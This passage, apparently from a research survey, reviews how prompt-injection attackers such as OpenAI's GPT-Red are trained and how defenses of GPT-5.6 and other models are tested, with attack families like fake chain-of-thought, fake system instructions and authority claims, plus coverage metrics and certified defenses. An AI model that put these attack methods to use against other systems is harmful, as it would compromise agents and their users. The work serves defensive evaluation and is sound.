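AdvGame's defender did much better than Self-RedTeam's against attacks that write readable prose, but slightly worse against GCG, which often produces gibberish. A developer who tested this defender only with the attacker it had trained against would have measured a failure rate of 11.3%, less than half the rate under GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their defense to readable attacks, so the gap is expected, but it shows how much the measured failure rate can depend on the attacker. The protection also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B,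 AdvGame lowered the DAN failure rate only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the attacker learned only the required format, the defender's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. They infer that a trained attacker supplies more diverse and challenging attacks, but the comparison measures only the defender and can't separate the effect of diversity from that of strength.

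AdvGame normally generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent parameters. Using only the newest parameters had a larger effect, raising the failure rate to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and 25.0% on DAN. This result fits the idea that training against only the latest opponent is unstable, although averaging parameters blends old versions together rather than keeping a population of them.

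### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train an attacker against many changing defenders. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a set of files and one defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as one tool response, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
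3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the results and revises. It then submits one final version.
4. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the threat model.
5. The defender receives the final attack and continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing the original task.
7. Training updates both models.

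In smaller experiments, as expected, the attacker found a strategy, its success rate dipped as the defender learned to stop it, and the attacker then found another. It started with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later used Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so they hadn't merely adapted to the newest. Defenders also became more robust against trained attackers than against attackers that stayed fixed.

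Self-play with a single defender often ended in mode collapse, while a varied population of defenders discouraged it. Like Self-RedTeam's result without private reasoning, this suggests that a changing defender alone may not keep an attacker varied.

In one demonstration, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the attacker had learned to probe for each model's weaknesses. This is better evidence of diversity than embedding distance because it depends on what the defenders block. But two versions of the same technique can fool different models, and the experiment doesn't measure how many families of attacks there were. For GPT-Red itself, the claim of strong diversity is based on people reading its attacks.

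Some of the test sets suggest that individual runs remained narrow. OpenAI built one set from a run that specialized in Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, another from a run that specialized in fake system instructions, and a third from a run that favored odd formatting and ambiguous cases. Pooling these sets gives a varied collection, as with SEMA's 14 attackers, but requires several training runs.

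### Testing GPT-5.6 with its own training attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6, and then used it again in most of the tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Apparently GPT-Red | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Held-out indirect injection exercise | GPT-Red, adapting to the model | Below 4% success per attempt |
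| Fake Chain-of-Thought set | An earlier trained attacker | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Attacks from a 2025 competition | People, replayed unchanged | Resisted 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The scores from just over 50% to 89% are for different test sets at the end of training, not a rise over time. The sets include the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and the held-out domain of agentic coding, which are hard tests of whether the defense carries over to stronger attacks and new tasks. On the set with the lowest score, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, although OpenAI notes that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score.

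For the indirect exercise, the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the success rate as successes divided by all queries to the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, the flagship model, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra, and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. On direct injections, Sol failed 0.05% of the time. A persistent attacker would break a larger share of scenarios than these rates suggest. However, the exercise left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model.

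GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This corresponds to the moment just after a patch in the three-family game. GPT-Red can do more than the attacker in that game, because it can query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it hasn't trained against the new model. The only human attacks in the table are static, and people had already found it hard to write successful attacks. Against GPT-5.1, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

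GPT-Red was by far the stronger attacker on the scenarios in that comparison. According to a footnote in the OpenAI paper, it isn't universally better, because humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Such attacks would be missing from both the training data and every adaptive test.

The jailbreak results fit this concern. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, and in a separate test using strategies from internal red teaming, OpenAI found Sol about as resistant as GPT-5.5. The large gains are in prompt injection, where GPT-Red was trained most.

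### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 and later models

Outside researchers confirm that GPT-5.6 resists familiar injections. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) placed the same injected text in three kinds of agent task. The injection succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases against GPT-5.6, compared with up to 12.2% against GPT-5.4.

That resistance may not extend to attackers with a different goal. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models against injections that leave most of a correct answer in place and alter one detail, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. With three attempts per case, these injections succeeded more often than ordinary ones against every model. On language tasks such as summarization, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign rose from 3.2% with ordinary injections to 36.7% with these. Gong and colleagues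 fixed the attacks in advance, so the increase required no adaptive search. The result concerns the attacker's goal rather than its phrasing, but the lesson for testing is the same. OpenAI's example goals for GPT-Red's indirect attacks, such as leaking data and deleting files, are mostly easier to recognize as foreign to the user's task.

The clearest picture of the attacker's next move comes from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, three of whom also developed PISmith. When they trained PISmith directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, it never succeeded, and neither did RL-Hammer. As in the *RAISED* test, the attackers had nothing to learn from, so these zeros aren't evidence of robustness. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attacks contains both successes and failures with probability

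$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

and only such a group provides a training signal. With $K=15$ and a success rate of 5%, about 54% of groups qualify. With a success rate of one in 10,000, about one group in 670 does.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained a small attacker against a sequence of defenders, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The attacker moved to the next defender only once it could occasionally succeed against that defender. Its success depended on the sequence. When it started on GPT-4o-mini, its success rate against Luna within ten attempts was only 1.4%, compared with 87.5% when it started on GPT-5-nano. When it skipped Luna, its success rate against Terra was 1.6%, compared with 45.0% when it trained against Luna first.

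| Target | GPT-Red, indirect injections, per attempt | Attacker trained on the sequence, per attempt | Same attacker, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |

The two attackers faced different tasks, and the models may have used different amounts of reasoning, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The models' ranking also changes, with Luna looking slightly safer than Terra against GPT-Red but far weaker than Terra against the newer attacker. The newer attacker had trained against both models and GPT-Red hadn't, so its advantage may come from better use of known techniques, from a new family of techniques, or from both. Yin and colleagues didn't test Sol.

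Their attacker also succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a model it had never trained against. This makes it less likely that the attacks only exploit quirks of one defender.

GPT-5.5, an earlier model that OpenAI trained with the help of GPT-Red's precursors, shows a similar gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested it on 1,024 web tasks, where the original injections succeeded 0.49% of the time. With up to 64 attempts that adapted to the model, the success rate rose to 65.23%. The more consequential attacks, which had to make the agent change something in an application, succeeded less often (28.52%) than those that only had to change the answer (81.43%).

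OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but there is still little outside evidence on the GPT-6 generation. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 models as coding agents that act in the physical world, with instructions injected into emails, vendor updates and device driver output. The injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time in all five model settings. Those percentages match 9 or 10 successes in 11 cases, which is too few cases to compare the models but enough to show that robustness measured on web pages and office tools may not extend to a robot arm.

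## Testing for attacks the training attacker missed

GPT-5.6 looked much less robust when outsiders attacked it with a program that OpenAI hadn't trained it against. A developer can look for such gaps before release in several ways, each of which misses some of them.

### A fresh attacker after the patch

The most direct check is to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender. Continuing to train the old attacker takes less compute, but it may try its abandoned techniques too rarely for training to reveal that they now work best. In Go, a separately trained attacker found a weakness that remained after nine rounds of training.

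Testing needs more than one fresh attacker, because each will also tend to settle on a few tricks. Suppose that each training run has a 20% chance of finding a particular attack family that the patch missed. The chance of overlooking that family is then 80% with one run, 33% with five and 4% with fourteen. These figures assume independent runs, but runs that share a starting model and a reward probably overlook some of the same families.

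A failed attack run also needs a control. PISmith, for example, never broke GPT-5.6 Luna, although a better-prepared attacker broke it easily. Testers can try the same attacker on a copy of the model with a known weakness. If the attacker can't find that weakness, its failure against the real defender is poor evidence of robustness.

### Families held out of training

Another test is to remove one whole attack family from the training data and then attack the defender with it. Let $\theta_{-z}$ be a defender trained without family $z$, and let $s_z$ be that family's success rate. The most cautious summary is the worst result over all families:

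$$\max_z\; s_z(\theta_{-z})$$

With eight families, this takes eight training runs. The results apply to the training method rather than the released model, which the developer will normally train on all eight. They are a reasonable guide to performance on unknown families only if those families differ from the training data about as much as the known families differ from one another.

Attack families are hard to separate because many attacks combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, labeled 4,663 injection templates from thirteen benchmarks and found that only 38.3% relied on a single class of technique. Obfuscation appeared on its own in 4 of the 252 templates that used it. A developer who files each attack under its most obvious technique and then holds out the "obfuscation" family may leave many obfuscated attacks in the training data.

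Attacks and tasks from other people's benchmarks are an easier substitute. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, a platform for running the same defense on many datasets, because many defenses that had looked effective on some benchmarks later did poorly on others. In their own tests, leading defenses also worked on some tasks and failed on others.

### One family at a time

A tester can also restrict the attacker to a single family of attacks, so that it can't drift toward an easier one. This is how Google found a weakness in Gemini 3.8 Flash that its general search had largely missed. Damianakis and Psounis cite an even larger effect from *The Framing Gap* (2026), where reframing one data-leak attack raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

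The obstacle is the number of attempts needed, since giving each of 34 techniques 150 attempts takes 5,100 attempts per scenario. Geng and colleagues reduce this number by having a language model rewrite each injection in ten styles and then revise the failures using feedback from the defense. Their program stops at the first success, so it can show that a defense is breakable but not how many of the ten styles would break it.

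### Human red teams

Human attackers can try techniques that nobody has listed, and in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues they collectively broke every scenario. Google has specialized human teams attack its Workspace products, and it catalogs new kinds of attack that its internal and external programs discover.

But most human attempts fail. In two public competitions included in the *SoK* collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. At that rate, ten people who each try 50 attacks will succeed about ten times in total, which is too few to map a model's weaknesses. Competitors who earn a prize for every break also have the same incentive as an automated attacker to repeat whatever works. Paying instead for the first success with each new technique would encourage them to look for new ones.

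### Results by family and by number of attempts

Whichever attacker a tester uses, the results should include success rates for each attack family. In the earlier worked example, one family worked 40% of the time even though the overall success rate was 3.4%.

Every row of a breakdown needs enough attempts. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, the usual 95% upper limit. Fifty failures with no successes are compatible with a 6% success rate, and lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300.

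Results should also report the number of attempts and the form of the attack. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Testing both ways produced a different ranking of the models and a different pattern of failures than either test alone.

### AutoPI and technique coverage

AutoPI, the attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built, uses a published list of techniques, PIAtlas, both to plan its search and to score the result. PIAtlas has six classes, each based on something an attacker can change about an injected text while keeping the request the same.

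| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The text's apparent source | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to an inspector | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 |
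| **Total** | | **34** | **132** |

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries the benchmark's standard template, if there is one. A language model then writes a short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If those fail, it reworks each one up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis. That allows up to $1+132\times4=529$ attempts, but AutoPI stops at the first success. The attacker knows the user's task and the goal of the injection but can't see inside the model.

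Technique coverage is then the share of the list that appears in at least one success. If $S$ is the set of successful injections, $L(x)$ the set of techniques in injection $x$, and $T$ the full list,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{x\in S}L(x)\big|}{|T|}$$

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in each text without knowing which attacker wrote it. A technique counts if at least two of the three calls find it. Labeling the text itself matters because only 78% of the labeled successes from AutoPI's basic sweep contained the technique AutoPI had asked for.

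The table compares attackers targeting Qwen3.6-35B on the AgentDojo benchmark. The third column gives the average number of techniques in a random sample of 98 successes. The last column gives the share of scenarios each attacker broke. The attackers had roughly equal computing budgets, except for the static template, which got one attempt.

| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes | Scenarios broken |
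|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10.4% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 20.4 | 57.3% |
| *Climbing the Hill* attacker | 21 | 38 | 16.5 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 18.9 | Not run on all tasks |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 20 | 35 | 14.9 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 22.9 | 42.9% |

The full sweep covered 91% of the techniques, and no other method covered more than 65%. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI also breaks more scenarios with less variety when it only reworks the template. That search found 20 techniques, all within its first 100 attempts, while the sweep had found 24 by then and 31 by the end.

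AutoPI's successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B used 31 of the 34 techniques, and the other three worked only for rival attackers. Every technique therefore appeared in at least one attack that worked on the model, but no single attacker succeeded with all 34.

Coverage is a fairly crude measure, though. A technique counts as fully covered after one success in one scenario. A label also shows only that the technique was present, not that it made the attack work. The rival methods produce longer injections with five or six sub-technique labels each, compared with about two for AutoPI's sweep, so their coverage may include techniques that were only padding.

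However, AutoPI searches the same list used to score it, so Damianakis and Psounis also measured embedding distance, which doesn't use the list. Over all scenarios, AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner were about equally varied under one embedding model, and PIMiner was more varied under the other. AutoPI was more varied under both models on the scenarios that the static template hadn't broken. The claim that AutoPI's attacks are more varied therefore depends partly on accepting its list as a measure of variety.

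Coverage is also hard to interpret when a model resists most attacks. AutoPI's full sweep succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, and those six attacks used nine techniques. Six attacks could hardly use all 34 techniques, so the result doesn't show that the other 25 fail.

### ASPIRE's count of vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage differently, counting each combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place where the injected text sits, such as a calendar entry. Its program maps the routes by which outside text could lead to a harmful action. One language model proposes tests of new routes, and another builds on routes that look promising.

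Alone, the exploring model found over three times as many vulnerabilities as the exploiting model but succeeded less often. Using both raised the success rate to 52.4% and the number of vulnerabilities found to 96, both higher than with either model alone, so finding more vulnerabilities doesn't have to lower the success rate.

The two measures also rank defenses differently. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities. MELON lowered the rate only to 51.0% but removed 18.8%. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, attack success rates against the two defenses were nearly equal. All six injection methods still worked in at least one case against each of PIGuard, MELON and Spotlighting.

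ASPIRE also gives an example of false confidence. VeriGrey, an older attack program, succeeded 67.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, by a slightly different measure. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash it succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, so a developer who kept rerunning it would have seen the problem almost disappear. ASPIRE's 52.4% is also for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The comparison favors ASPIRE, because it writes the user's request and chooses the harmful outcome, while VeriGrey has to use the benchmark's. Still, ASPIRE's cases include real failures that the benchmark's cases missed.

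### Techniques missing from the list

An attacker could cover all 34 techniques and still miss an entire family of attacks, because coverage is measured only against the list. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and treat the set's completeness as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. The hypothesis has some support, since none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classification schemes needed a seventh class, but those schemes describe attacks that people had already seen. One condition for adding a class is that it recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, so the list will omit a new kind of attack while it is least familiar.

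PIAtlas also deliberately leaves out how an injection reaches the model and what it is meant to make the model do, though both can matter. Early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 had a weakness that depended on where the text arrived, and Gong and colleagues got past defenses by altering one detail of an otherwise correct answer. Geng and colleagues describe a related case, which they consider fundamentally hard, where the injected task matches the user's own. If a user asks a question about a document in which an attacker has planted a false answer, the model can do what the user asked and still be wrong.

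An agent's developer can list every tool the agent can use, and so can measure what fraction of them the attacks reached. ASPIRE reached 60 of the 61 tools that bring in outside content, but only 52 of the 90 that take actions. The other 38 action tools may be safe or may just need a better attack, but the developer knows which ones they are.

### Estimating the families nobody has seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate what a sample is missing without a complete list. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Count the successes, $n$, and the families that appear exactly once among them, $n_1$. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will belong to a new family is

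$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

To see why, set aside one success at random. Its family is absent from the rest only if that family appeared once, which has probability $n_1/n$. The success set aside plays the part of the next one. In symbols, if family $z$ makes up a share $p_z$ of the attacker's successes and the draws are independent, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n_1]}{n}=\sum_z p_z(1-p_z)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected total share of the families that $n-1$ successes would miss.

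If 1,000 successes include two families that appear once each, the estimate is $2/1000$, or 0.2%. Because $p_z$ measures how often this attacker succeeds with each family, the estimate predicts only what this attacker would find if it kept going. It doesn't show that the developer has seen 99.8% of the danger.

The earlier attacker with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.05$) shows how far apart the two can be. It used claims of authority once in 185,000 attacks, and these worked 30% of the time. They would make up about one in 550,000 of its successes. A sample of 1,000 successes would almost certainly contain only fiction and translation, each many times over, so the estimate would be 0%. That estimate is very accurate for the attacker's next success, but anyone who chose to claim authority would still get through 30% of the time.

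Mode collapse lowers this estimate. An attacker with a single family has $n_1=0$, so its estimate is 0% and it appears to have found everything, while a varied attacker with 40 one-off families in 1,000 successes gets 4%. PIMiner's results were similarly misleading. It averaged 20.4 techniques in samples of 98 successes and reached only 22 with more than 500, so it had nearly stopped finding new ones, but its competitors' successful attacks used twelve others.

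Labeling can also miss new families. A program that must label each attack from a fixed list of families will never report an unlisted one, so unlisted families can't add to $n_1$.

Good–Turing estimation still helps decide when to stop sampling from one attacker and switch to another, but comparing attackers is more informative. Six of the 31 techniques (19%) in AutoPI's successful attacks had not appeared in any successful attack by its three rivals.

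### Guarantees that don't depend on an attacker

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has found. For image classifiers, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a widely used one in 2019, called randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability of the top label and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. No change smaller than

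$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $R$ is the straight-line distance between the two images. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds against every attacker, but it covers only small changes and takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical image, a change of that size moves each color value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it.

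Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, does something similar for text. A filter examines the prompt and every version with up to $d$ tokens removed from the end. If the filter recognizes a harmful request with nothing added, an ending of up to $d$ tokens can't hide it, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in the text, the filter has to check many more versions, such as 24,858 for a 50-token request with three tokens inserted. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the attacker rewrites the request as fiction, and checking so many versions creates more chances to reject a harmless prompt.

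Developers can limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. CaMeL plans the agent's actions in advance and uses a separate model, without access to tools, to read outside text. An injection might change an email address that this model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan. Rules can block the agent from sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted source. Damianakis and Psounis note that the protection covers only the agent's actions and the flow of data between them, so planted text can still distort a summary.

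Other system-level defenses are less strict. Damianakis and Psounis replayed their injections against DRIFT as well as Progent and ROPE. DRIFT enforces rules on the agent's actions and isolates injected text, but 2.6% of the injections still worked against it. The three defenses lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, far more than Ma and colleagues had measured for Progent and ROPE, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and setup.

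A security proof also applies only when its assumptions hold. The MELON paper's title calls MELON a provable defense, but Nasr and colleagues' search nearly always got past it.

### What developers report

Leading developers now acknowledge the limits of fixed tests. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that known attacks can give "a false sense of security". They also cite that card and Google's Gemini 4 Argon report as examples of stating how many attempts the attacker had. Both companies still replay a fixed set of attacks from a public competition alongside their adaptive tests.

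Information about attack techniques is much scarcer. OpenAI relies on people to read GPT-Red's attacks and judge how diverse they are. Google assesses the coverage of Gemini 4 Argon's misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to attack, but it organizes both assessments by field of misuse, such as cybersecurity, rather than by attack technique.

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that outsiders can't compare coverage between these companies' attackers, because each company relies on inspection or its own set of strategies. They recommend that benchmarks publish which techniques their attacks contain and evaluations report coverage and results for each class next to the overall success rate.
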